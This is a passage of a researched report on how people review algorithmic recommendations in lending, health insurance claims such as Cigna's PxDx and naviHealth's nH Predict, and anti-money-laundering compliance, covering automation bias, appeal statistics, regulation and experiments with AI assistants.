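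Refusals are no easier to judge. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 50 out of 1,000 white applicants and 135 out of 1,000 Black applicants with otherwise identical files. Race then accounts for 85 of the 135 refusals of Black applicants. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, the gap was widest among applicants with low credit scores, high debts relative to income, or large loans relative to the value of the home. Most of those 85 applicants would therefore have a real weakness in their files. A conscientious reviewer who looks for a reason to refuse them will find one and can truthfully record it.

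To catch these cases, she would have to remember how the tool treated similar white applicants weeks earlier, or compare its recommendation with her own view of what the applicant deserves. She is unlikely to remember well enough, and her own view would help only if it were fair. The German professionals' treatment of Italian applicants shows that it may not be.

### Monitoring results by group

A bank can use its records to detect a gap in recommendations between two groups that a reviewer can't see in a single file. In the invented example, if the two groups' applications are otherwise alike, the bank would need about 180 recommendations for each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. A large lender may collect that many in days or weeks, but an individual reviewer might never see enough to notice it.

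The bank should compare the tool's recommendations with the final decisions, because the difference shows what the reviewers changed. If the tool recommends refusing 13.5 per cent of Black applicants and 5 per cent of white applicants, and the final figures are 13 and 5 per cent, review has corrected very little. If the tool recommends refusing both groups at the same rate but the final rates differ, the bias comes from the overrides. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, including a review of overrides, but did not test whether it reduces discrimination.

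Real groups of applicants are rarely alike, so a gap in refusals is not proof of discrimination. The bank has to adjust for income, debts and other signs of risk, and people can disagree about which adjustments are fair. Adjusting for postcode, for example, could hide the effect that Bowen and colleagues found for cities. The bank also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. American mortgage lenders collect this information for later analysis but are not allowed to use it in the decision. A lender without it would have to guess from names or addresses and would sometimes be wrong.

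Comparing groups also can't show which applicants the tool treated unfairly. To find them, the bank can use Bowen and colleagues' method and run the same application through the tool twice, changing only the name or the city. The bank can then reconsider any application whose recommendation changes, even if the reviewer found a plausible reason to refuse it. The test covers only the details that the bank thinks to change. It is also harder to use on the reviewer, who may recognise an application she has already seen, so comparing groups remains the more practical way to check her decisions.

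## Insurance claims and underwriting with algorithmic recommendations

A bank mainly decides once, when someone applies for a loan, but an insurer decides twice. In underwriting, it decides whether to insure the applicant and at what price. Later, when the customer falls ill or has an accident, it decides whether to pay the claim. Mistakes in underwriting resemble those in lending, since a good applicant pays too much or gets no cover. Wrongly refusing a claim harms someone who has already bought cover and may be too ill to argue. The best-documented failures of human review are wrongly refused claims in American health insurance.

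### Why refusals need a doctor, and doctors lack time

In many American states, a health insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after a company doctor has reviewed it. Underwriting usually has no such requirement. The medical review protects patients but makes refusing a claim expensive. Former insurance executives told ProPublica that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screens the claim before a doctor, called a medical director, reviews it. The insurer therefore saves money by paying claims for cheap tests without reviewing them.

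The volume of decisions is also large. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 in Medicare Advantage alone. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Prior authorisation means that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. KFF had earlier found an overall denial rate of just under 8 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, doctors would have about 3.7 million refusals a year to examine.

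An insurer in this position can pay small claims without checking them, check them properly at a loss, or make the check cheaper. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, used to pay such claims without checking them, then switched to a cheaper check.

### Cigna's matching program

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna's staff had listed the tests and procedures that the company accepted for particular illnesses. The program compared the procedure on each bill with the diagnosis. If the pair was not on the list, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors then signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

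Internal records showed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At five minutes per file, those denials would have taken her at least five years of full-time work.

PxDx was a simple matching program that used a list and no machine learning, so the failure was in the review. A list like this will sometimes be wrong about an unusual patient, and its output goes to a doctor because the doctor can read the file and notice. A more sophisticated model would still have needed someone to do that. The doctors did not open the files, so there is little need to explain their agreement by misplaced trust or tiredness. Training them to resist automation bias would have changed very little, because Cigna had built a process in which there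 was nothing to check and sent the doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

In a 2014 company presentation, Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. A proper review of each claim would have cost a few hundred dollars, more than the denial saved, so a real review was never likely.

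Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and do not stop anyone receiving care. Cigna's account of automatic approvals is compatible with the reporting, since a program that compares codes can approve matches as well as flag mismatches, but ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved. The dispute is over what Cigna's doctors did with the mismatches, which the company declined to explain.

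No one outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Some of the tests were probably unnecessary, and some bills may have carried the wrong code. The Maryland Insurance Administration objected to the review process itself, telling ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the program's output would find it difficult to meet the state's requirement of an objective and flexible review. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members made a similar claim in a California class action, alleging that Cigna broke that state's rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

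### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

PxDx dealt with bills of a few hundred dollars, while the tool nH Predict is used for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital and a few extra weeks can cost a family its savings. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

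Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news outlet STAT, described how the tool works. Staff at naviHealth enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software looks for similar people in a database of six million past patients and estimates the patient's length of stay and discharge date. One employee let the reporters watch the software process the details of a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. It estimated that he would stay 17 days.

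A length-of-stay estimate based on similar patients describes how long they stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether patients have family to help them and whether they can afford to remain. If many earlier patients left because their money ran out, a tool could predict stays accurately and still recommend too little care. Even a good estimate of the average will be too short for many patients.

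A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, then follows the patient and gathers the records. The coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them. If the coordinator doubts that the patient still qualifies, the case goes to a medical director, who can refuse more days. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators working on continuing stays and 122 medical directors in all.

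Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that coordinators had a target in 2022 to keep the combined length of their patients' stays within 3 per cent of nH Predict's estimate. In 2023, the margin fell to less than 1 per cent. Three former employees described intense pressure to meet the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company dismissed her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

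The company said that the target rested on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Under an overall target, one patient's long stay can offset another's short one, but a coordinator's caseload is too small for these differences to cancel out reliably. Suppose she has 30 patients in a month with an average estimate of 17 days, that the tool is right on average, and that patients' real needs typically differ from its estimates by about eight days. Her total would then vary by about 9 per cent from month to month by chance alone. Even if she gave every patient exactly the right care, she would exceed a 1 per cent margin in almost half of all months, so she could dependably meet the target only by cutting some stays short.

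### Did the tool decide?

UnitedHealth says that only physicians deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the case, but have not used it in prior authorisation since May 2023.

STAT found at least one case that does not fit this description. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. She could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". However, her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, which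 did not yet own naviHealth.

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the tool could still have considerable influence. An earlier review date gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it herself, but each added day counts against her target, so she has a reason to refer the case instead. The medical director may then judge the file without seeing the tool's estimate. Lynch and the other former employees said that some coordinators stopped asking for more time, and the director's independence would not help those coordinators' patients.

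### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to make "meritless coverage determinations" that were not based on patients' medical needs. No court has yet ruled on whether that is true.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promises in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions on claims, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. A verdict for either side would therefore not establish whether the denials were medically right.

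The case is now in discovery. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether it was designed to replace physicians' judgment (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce coordinators' performance records and documents from its internal AI review board, but not the source code. The court did not yet rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

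By August 2026, the two sides were also arguing about what the patients had paid for their policies. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients say they overpaid for policies that promised review by clinicians. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence under the "filed-rate" doctrine, which broadly limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and sets a trial-ready date of about December 2027.

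### What successful appeals can't show

Critics of these tools often point to how many denials insurers reverse on appeal. The most recent figures come from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), whose *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) treats the reversals as a reason for concern about the original decisions. According to PALTmed's summary (2026), the study examined requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility made in June 2024 to 19 insurers, which covered about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. Patients or their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those.

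Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed against 180, and the insurers reversed 171 of those, or 95 per cent. Nobody re-examined the other 820. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent. This is the selective labels problem again, because a denial is reviewed only if someone contests it. The table applies the same calculation to KFF's figures for all three kinds of care that the inspector general studied.

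| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Appeals about nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as the others, but the lowest possible error rates are fairly close. The highest possible rates are unlikely because they would require nearly every patient who did not appeal to have had a strong case, and people with strong cases probably appeal more often. Still, some of them don't appeal because they are ill, don't know that they can, or find it easier to pay. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial.

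Even the lowest figure is uncertain, because an insurer may reverse a decision without thinking it made a mistake. KFF points out that an unresolved appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and that losing there lowers the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that receives few appeals may prefer to concede them. The patient's doctor may also have sent new records with the appeal, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable given the information available at the time.

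A failed appeal does not reliably show that a denial was right. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed to the company, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test justified. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member with a broken leg, lost two appeals over her nursing-home stay before a judge ordered the company to pay for the whole stay.

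The inspector general's figures also measure insurers' decisions in general, with or without AI. ASHE reports that insurers reversed 97 per cent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued for admission requests in June 2024. By UnitedHealth's account, coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests a year earlier, so the figure can't be the tool's error rate. The Lokken complaint states that only 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. Rogin, reporting for PBS, gave the same percentage for 49 million health insurance denials in 2021, so the complaint's figure may be for health insurance in general. If only two in every 1,000 denials are appealed, the reversal rate is little evidence of how many of the other 998 were wrong.

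Patients don't appeal approvals, so appeal statistics leave out cases where a tool or a coordinator allows three weeks of care when two would do. To learn how often approvals and denials are wrong, an insurer would have to give a random sample of each to independent doctors.

### Little evidence on underwriters and claims handlers

Experiments that give AI advice to working underwriters or claims handlers are hard to find, and nothing seems comparable to the field studies of loan officers. The best substitute is the record of what happened when insurers introduced these systems, but other changes at the same time make it impossible to isolate the tool's effect.

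*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on documents from three large insurers. According to Axios (2024), the report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorisation rose each year while the company was automating the process. The Minnesota court, citing the same report, says that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth was a contractor whose business was to reduce the cost of such care, and it brought its own staff and procedures, so denials could have risen without anyone deferring to an algorithm. The higher rate also doesn't show whether the extra denials were wrong, since STAT itself reported that nursing homes have long kept some patients longer than necessary.

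Denial rates depend heavily on company policy. The 19 insurers in the inspector general's study denied between 0.4 and 23 per cent of requests for nursing-facility admission. Any differences in their members' health are probably too small to explain a gap that wide.

Underwriters have more in common with loan officers, because they too may know something about an applicant that the model doesn't, and may want to close a sale. Their overrides would be harder to evaluate. Suppose an underwriter accepts 200 homeowners whom the model would have refused, and one home in 100 has a serious claim each year. After a year, she has about two claims to learn from. The insurer might have to wait a decade to judge her decisions fairly, and by then it would have replaced the model. With so little feedback, underwriters could easily trust a tool too much or too little for years without anyone noticing.

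### Rules for insurers

American states have responded to cases like these mainly by restricting who may refuse care. California's act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to decide on medical necessity. It also forbids an AI tool from basing its output solely on data about a group of patients, a rule aimed at predictions like nH Predict's. A Texas law passed in 2025 bars firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make any part of an adverse decision.

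A rule requiring a doctor to decide would not by itself have stopped PxDx, since a doctor signed every denial. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 addresses the problem more directly by requiring a medical director to review each medical denial individually, use independent judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. It will still be hard to enforce without records of how long the director had the file open and what he read. Laws like these allow approvals to remain automatic, which makes sense if the main worry is wrongful refusal, but they give nobody a reason to look for wrongful approvals.

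State laws generally don't govern coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, for the same reason that most of the Lokken claims failed. Federal rules that have applied since 2024 require these plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to have a physician or other suitable professional review any denial on medical grounds. In February 2024, Medicare's administrators added guidance that closely fits nH Predict. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end the patient's care based on that prediction alone. UnitedHealth's process complies if the company has described it accurately. The guidance doesn't address staff targets tied to the prediction, which could have much the same effect as ending care based on the prediction alone.

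Rules on underwriting focus on the insurer's controls and do not settle whether a person must make the decision. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that about half the states had issued by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing AI, including tools they buy from vendors. How strict the controls should be depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision. An insurer could therefore qualify for less strict controls by adding a nominal reviewer, unless the regulator asks what the reviewer does. Colorado goes further on discrimination, with a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state introduced detailed testing and governance requirements for life insurers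 in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems in insurance that the EU's AI Act does not class as high-risk. The Act itself covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so the opinion matters most for claims handling and for products such as car and home insurance. In it, EIOPA explains to national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to AI, without creating new duties. It asks for human oversight in proportion to the risk, by suitably trained staff.

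EIOPA has also surveyed insurers about their use of AI. In its April 2024 report, half of the non-life insurers and 24 per cent of the life insurers said they already used it. They answered before most of today's language models existed, so current use is probably higher. The figures count every company that uses AI anywhere in the business, so an insurer with one customer-service chatbot counts the same as one that prices every policy with a model. They don't measure how many decisions begin with an AI recommendation or how often staff depart from it.

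## Compliance review of alerts, screening hits and documents

Compliance departments learn even less about their worst mistakes than lenders and insurers do. Borrowers who are wrongly refused and patients whose insurers wrongly stop paying can complain, but a money launderer whose transactions a bank wrongly clears has no reason to report the error. An AI tool that speeds up compliance review could therefore add to these mistakes without anyone noticing.

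### From a monitoring rule to a report

Suppose a small car-repair shop starts paying in much more cash than before. At a typical bank, the case can go through five steps.

1. Monitoring rule. Software compares each transaction with conditions that the bank set beforehand, such as several cash deposits in one week that each fall just below a reporting limit. Some banks also use statistical models that look for behaviour unusual for that kind of customer.
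2. Alert. The shop's deposits meet the condition, and the software puts an alert in a queue.
3. First analyst. An analyst looks at the shop's profile, its recent payments and any earlier alerts. She either closes the alert as harmless, ideally with a note of her reasons, or passes it on.
4. Investigator. A more experienced colleague looks at the customer as a whole, may ask for invoices, and checks who is on the other side of the payments.
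5. Report. If the suspicion remains, the bank reports it to the authorities, usually a national financial intelligence unit. The bank generally may not tell the customer, and it often never hears what became of the report.

When a customer's name matches one on a sanctions list, the hit goes through a similar process, but the analyst only has to decide whether the two are the same person. A date of birth or passport number can often settle that, whereas no single document settles whether the repair shop's cash came from repairs.

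AI tools can rank alerts, recommend which to close, read a customer's documents or draft reports. A recommendation probably matters most at the step where most alerts are closed.

Most alerts turn out to be harmless. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, a literature review by Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025), describes high false-positive rates as a persistent problem that tires analysts and undermines their trust in the software. Exact rates call for caution, partly because vendors of replacement systems benefit from quoting high ones and partly because banks rarely know which alerts were harmless. A bank that counts an alert as false whenever it leads to no report is relying on the analyst's decision. Suppose 200 of 10,000 alerts involve laundering and analysts miss 60 of them. The bank will record that 98.6 per cent of alerts were false, when the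 true figure is 98 per cent. The difference is small, but a tool trained on those records would learn to treat the 60 missed cases as harmless.

### Why missed cases do the most damage

If the first analyst escalates a harmless alert, the investigator will probably discover the mistake, after some wasted work and perhaps a few awkward questions for the customer. If the analyst closes a true alert, normally nobody looks at it again (the selective labels problem), so that mistake tends to go uncorrected.

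Most of these misses are omission errors. If the tool explicitly recommended closing the alert, a reviewer who accepts that advice technically makes a commission error, but the bank has still missed a problem that the tool failed to flag.

Sometimes the system raises no alert. Diaz and colleagues report that Commonwealth Bank of Australia was fined A$700 million in 2018 after failing to report more than 53,000 large transactions at its cash deposit machines. They say analysts assumed the system was reliable and so did not escalate anomalies. That would be a clear omission error, but the account is second-hand and does not describe what the analysts saw.

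Unnecessary escalation also causes harm. An analyst who distrusts a good tool and escalates everything can give investigators so many false cases that the true ones are hard to find, while honest customers wait for their payments.

### Ten thousand alerts

Suppose again, as an invented example, that 200 of a bank's 10,000 alerts are true. An AI tool recommends closing 8,000 alerts, including 20 of the true ones, and leaves the other 2,000 for full review. Analysts would have to find only 20 wrong closures among the 8,000. If they accept 95 per cent of those 20, they miss 19 true cases and catch one.

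It would be hard to blame analysts for following the tool's advice to close, because that advice is right 99.75 per cent of the time. An analyst who handles 50 of these recommendations a day would meet a wrong one about every eight working days, and would not be told which one was wrong.

If the analysts also reject 5 per cent of the sound closures, they send 399 harmless alerts to the investigators to catch that one case. Leaving aside the analysts' own time, their review is worth having only if missing a case is more than 399 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. That could easily be true of a payment that finances an attack, but probably not of a minor fraud.

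The tool could reduce the total number of missed cases even though analysts miss these 19. If they worked through all 10,000 alerts unaided, they might miss 60 of the 200 true cases. With the tool, they have only 2,000 alerts to study closely, so they might miss fewer than 60 in total, including any they miss among the other 180 true cases. In that case, a bank that rejected the tool because of the 19 would miss more laundering.

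The bank can't see any of these numbers directly, and it will notice the saving in work first. Diaz and colleagues, for example, report that a system at IDB Bank in New York cut manual work after alerts by 60 per cent. A saving like that doesn't show how many cases were missed, and a tool could achieve it by recommending closure too freely.

The bank can look for missed cases by re-checking a random sample of closed alerts. If the analysts accept 95 per cent of the closure recommendations, they close 7,600 alerts on the tool's advice, 19 of them wrongly. The table assumes that the second check is always right.

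| Closures re-checked | Missed cases found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 400 | 1 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 7% |
| 4,000 | 10 | Almost zero |

A sample of 400 contains one missed case on average, but more than a third of such samples contain none. A manager who sees a clean sample may wrongly conclude that the tool misses nothing. Even if the sample contains one missed case, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total number of missed cases runs from one to about 100. Second checkers also make mistakes, and one who wrongly objects to 1 per cent of sound closures would raise about four false objections for every true one.

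The bank could concentrate its checks on the customers it considers riskiest. If ten of the 19 missed cases were among the 760 closures for those customers, checking 400 of these closures would find about five of the ten. It would not find the nine cases outside that group, so the bank would still need to check some of the other closures or plant test cases.

### An experiment with compliance staff

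Diaz and colleagues found few studies of how anti-money-laundering staff work with AI. Bagashvili's master's thesis, *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2025), reports an experiment with 52 of the roughly 60 employees in a Georgian bank's anti-money-laundering division.

Each employee completed four tasks: reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching news about a company for signs of risk, and checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account. Half of them, chosen at random, used a chatbot based on a large language model for only the first and third tasks. The other half used it for only the second and fourth, so each task was done both with and without AI.

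| Average per task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13.8 minutes | 28.5 minutes |
| Accuracy | 83.9% | 78.3% |
| Corrections needed | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

The time saving is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in accuracy is less certain (p = 0.012), because the statistical test treated 104 pairs of results as independent although each employee supplied two pairs. Age and experience had no detectable effect on how people performed with the AI.

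In the thesis, results that took longer with AI were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), while without AI the link was weak and could be chance (0.16). Perhaps the slower employees were checking the chatbot's answers, though differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern. Employees tended to be more satisfied with more accurate results when they worked without AI (0.35), but satisfaction and accuracy were barely related when they worked with it (0.09). Using AI may have made them worse at judging how well they had done. But at least half of the satisfaction ratings for AI-assisted work were the maximum, which left little room for a correlation to appear.

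The experiment can't measure automation bias because Bagashvili does not report how often the chatbot was wrong or what employees did when it was. One participant did report mistakes, writing that AI tools sometimes lose context and take extra effort to correct.

None of the four tasks involved reviewing an alert. The employees mostly had to find and summarise information, whereas an analyst reviewing an alert has to judge whether an innocent explanation is true. Two of the documents were in foreign languages, which favours a tool that can translate. The thesis is also inconsistent about its design, as the abstract describes two separate groups and five tasks. The thesis is reasonable evidence that a chatbot can save compliance staff time on documents, at one bank and in the short term.

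### Court files that nobody contests

A study of court work gives a better idea of how reviewers handle wrong advice. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so the court's staff may be the only people who check the claim. They spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements. As with a closed alert, an error is likely to stay hidden because nobody objects.

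*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. About 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, six had defects this serious, and the court granted all 92. People made these errors under time pressure, and any AI assistant should be compared with their actual performance, not with perfect review.

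The researchers then built an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It finds passages relevant to a requirement, confirms that they appear in the file, and then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied. The reviewer can open each cited page. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant.

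Students with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with about 88 per cent for those without it, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent. Students with the assistant also spent 25.9 per cent less time on each requirement.

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some in cases that unassisted students had judged correctly. Judging by the accuracy figures, the students also appear to have rejected a good deal of sound advice. The assistant alone was right about 93 per cent of the time, so roughly 73 of every 1,000 recommendations were wrong. If the students had corrected 37 of those, just over half, and followed all the sound advice, they would have been right about 964 times. They were right about 937 times, so they must have rejected at least 27 or so sound recommendations. Their lead of about one percentage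 point over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

The study provides less evidence about the most serious mistakes, because serious defects were rare. Unassisted students caught the defect in eight of 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, and assisted students in nine of 11. The difference was larger for requests for too much money, which assisted students caught in 17 of 18 reviews and unassisted students in 11 of 18. But most of the overall gain came from assisted students raising fewer false objections. It is therefore not evidence that a similar tool would help a compliance department miss 6 per cent fewer money launderers.

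The citations probably helped, since a student could check a quoted date in seconds. Citations are less useful for finding what the assistant overlooked, because the reviewer still has to search the rest of the file. In compliance, the overlooked material often contains the problem. For example, an assistant can correctly quote an invoice that explains one payment and miss ten other payments that have no invoice.

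The students also worked in better conditions than court staff do. They had more than twice as long per case and a checklist that the court does not normally use, and they worked for only one session, so they had little time to grow complacent. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether people continue to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### bunq's assumption about its customers

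The Georgian bank and the Los Angeles researchers added AI to checks that people already made, while the Dutch online bank bunq used data to replace one. Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with a customer. According to the trade publication Computable, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank and supervisor, wanted bunq to explicitly ask every new customer about this.

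Instead, bunq gave each new customer a "regular user profile". It had developed the profile with data analysis and AI, and most of its customers fitted it. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, a law firm's summary of the case, gives the example of a customer aged between 18 and 60 with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq then monitored transactions to see whether a customer's profile needed to change, and asked questions where necessary.

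DNB did not accept that giving everyone the same profile established the purpose of each relationship, and in 2019 it instructed bunq to change its methods. bunq took the dispute to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law. In October 2022, the tribunal ruled that the law does not prescribe how a bank must establish the purpose. It also found that starting from a reasoned assumption did not prevent bunq from assessing a customer's risks (Holland FinTech, 2022). Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* concludes that Dutch banks can ask new customers for less information where possible and make more use of machine learning.

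On the same day, bunq (2022) told its users that it had won a historic case, but the victory was only partial. The tribunal agreed with DNB that bunq had not properly investigated where customers' money came from and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, who hold prominent public positions. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds that bunq had failed in its duty to establish who ultimately owned its business customers.

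Diaz and colleagues describe the ruling as requiring regulators to assess a system's performance instead of favouring manual methods. Allen & Overy reads it more narrowly, as giving banks some discretion over how they meet some of their obligations. That discretion doesn't mean bunq's method catches more laundering than asking customers does.

A customer can easily lie in answer to the question DNB wanted asked, but even a false answer gives a later analyst something specific to compare with the payments. If the bank begins with an assumption instead, it learns what is distinctive about a customer mainly by following up transactions that don't fit, so this method works only as well as the bank reviews its alerts.

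### Four files and a fine

In May 2025, DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for poor monitoring between January 2021 and May 2022, a period that ended before the tribunal's ruling. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) says bunq did not sufficiently follow up on warning signs in the files of four high-risk customers.

In its full decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), DNB found that bunq's monitoring system missed some striking transactions but raised alerts on many others. bunq mostly dismissed these alerts with no reasoning, or with reasoning that DNB could not follow. When its analysts investigated further, they looked almost entirely at the individual transaction and not at the customer as a whole.

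bunq expected one customer, a flower trader, to handle €20,000 to €40,000 a month. After many alerts, bunq asked the company about its business. An analyst noted that the expected turnover was now €1.5 million a month, at least 37 times the original estimate. The analyst wrote that the company's documents "show full transparency from the user" and asked for approval to close the matter. The request was approved.

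The company had said that it bought flowers in Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia and Israel, but DNB found no transactions with suppliers there. It found many large payments to and from businesses that the company had never mentioned, and the file contained no sign that bunq had asked about these payments. The bank's own records already held the evidence against the company's explanation, just as the loan officer who approves on a green light already has the payslips on file.

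DNB does not attribute the closures to AI in its announcement, so the fine shows how badly people can review alerts but is not evidence of automation bias. A language model asked to summarise the company's letter might have produced an equally reassuring note. But a tool that compared the suppliers named in the letter with the list of payments could have exposed the mismatch quickly.

bunq acknowledged in 2023 that it might have missed some risk indicators by accident, and it completed a remedial programme at the end of 2024. It appealed against the fine in November 2025, and the case was still open when DNB last updated its announcement that December.

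DNB's selection method was sensible for finding failures, but the four files can't show how often bunq's analysts made such mistakes. DNB chose from customers whom bunq had rated as high-risk and whose data looked unusual. To select private customers, it ran a statistical model that searches for unusual transaction patterns, and its supervisors then used their own knowledge to decide which files to open.

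## Explanations, forced judgment and planted errors as remedies

A firm can try to improve review by showing reviewers the tool's reasons, making them judge a case before they see the recommendation, or testing them with deliberate errors. These measures address different causes of poor review, so one that helps an inattentive analyst may do nothing for a loan officer who distrusts a good model. Researchers have tried few of these measures on people who decide real loans, claims or alerts.

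### When the tool's reasons don't fit together

Explaining a tool's recommendation gives reviewers something to check. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either made alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

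Lu explains the result in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview in ASU News, which his university publishes. The algorithm was already very accurate, and the improvement came from the fairly small number of mistakes that evaluators corrected. Seeing the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. They were more likely to disagree when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other. In an invented example, a tool recommends refusing an applicant because of unstable income but also lists the applicant's years in the same job as a strength.

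Evaluators whose way of deciding differed from the algorithm's disagreed with it more, but this difference did not improve the joint decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse. According to the interview's introduction, officers did better when they "were encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. But the experiment varied what officers could see, so it is weak evidence for telling staff to be more sceptical.

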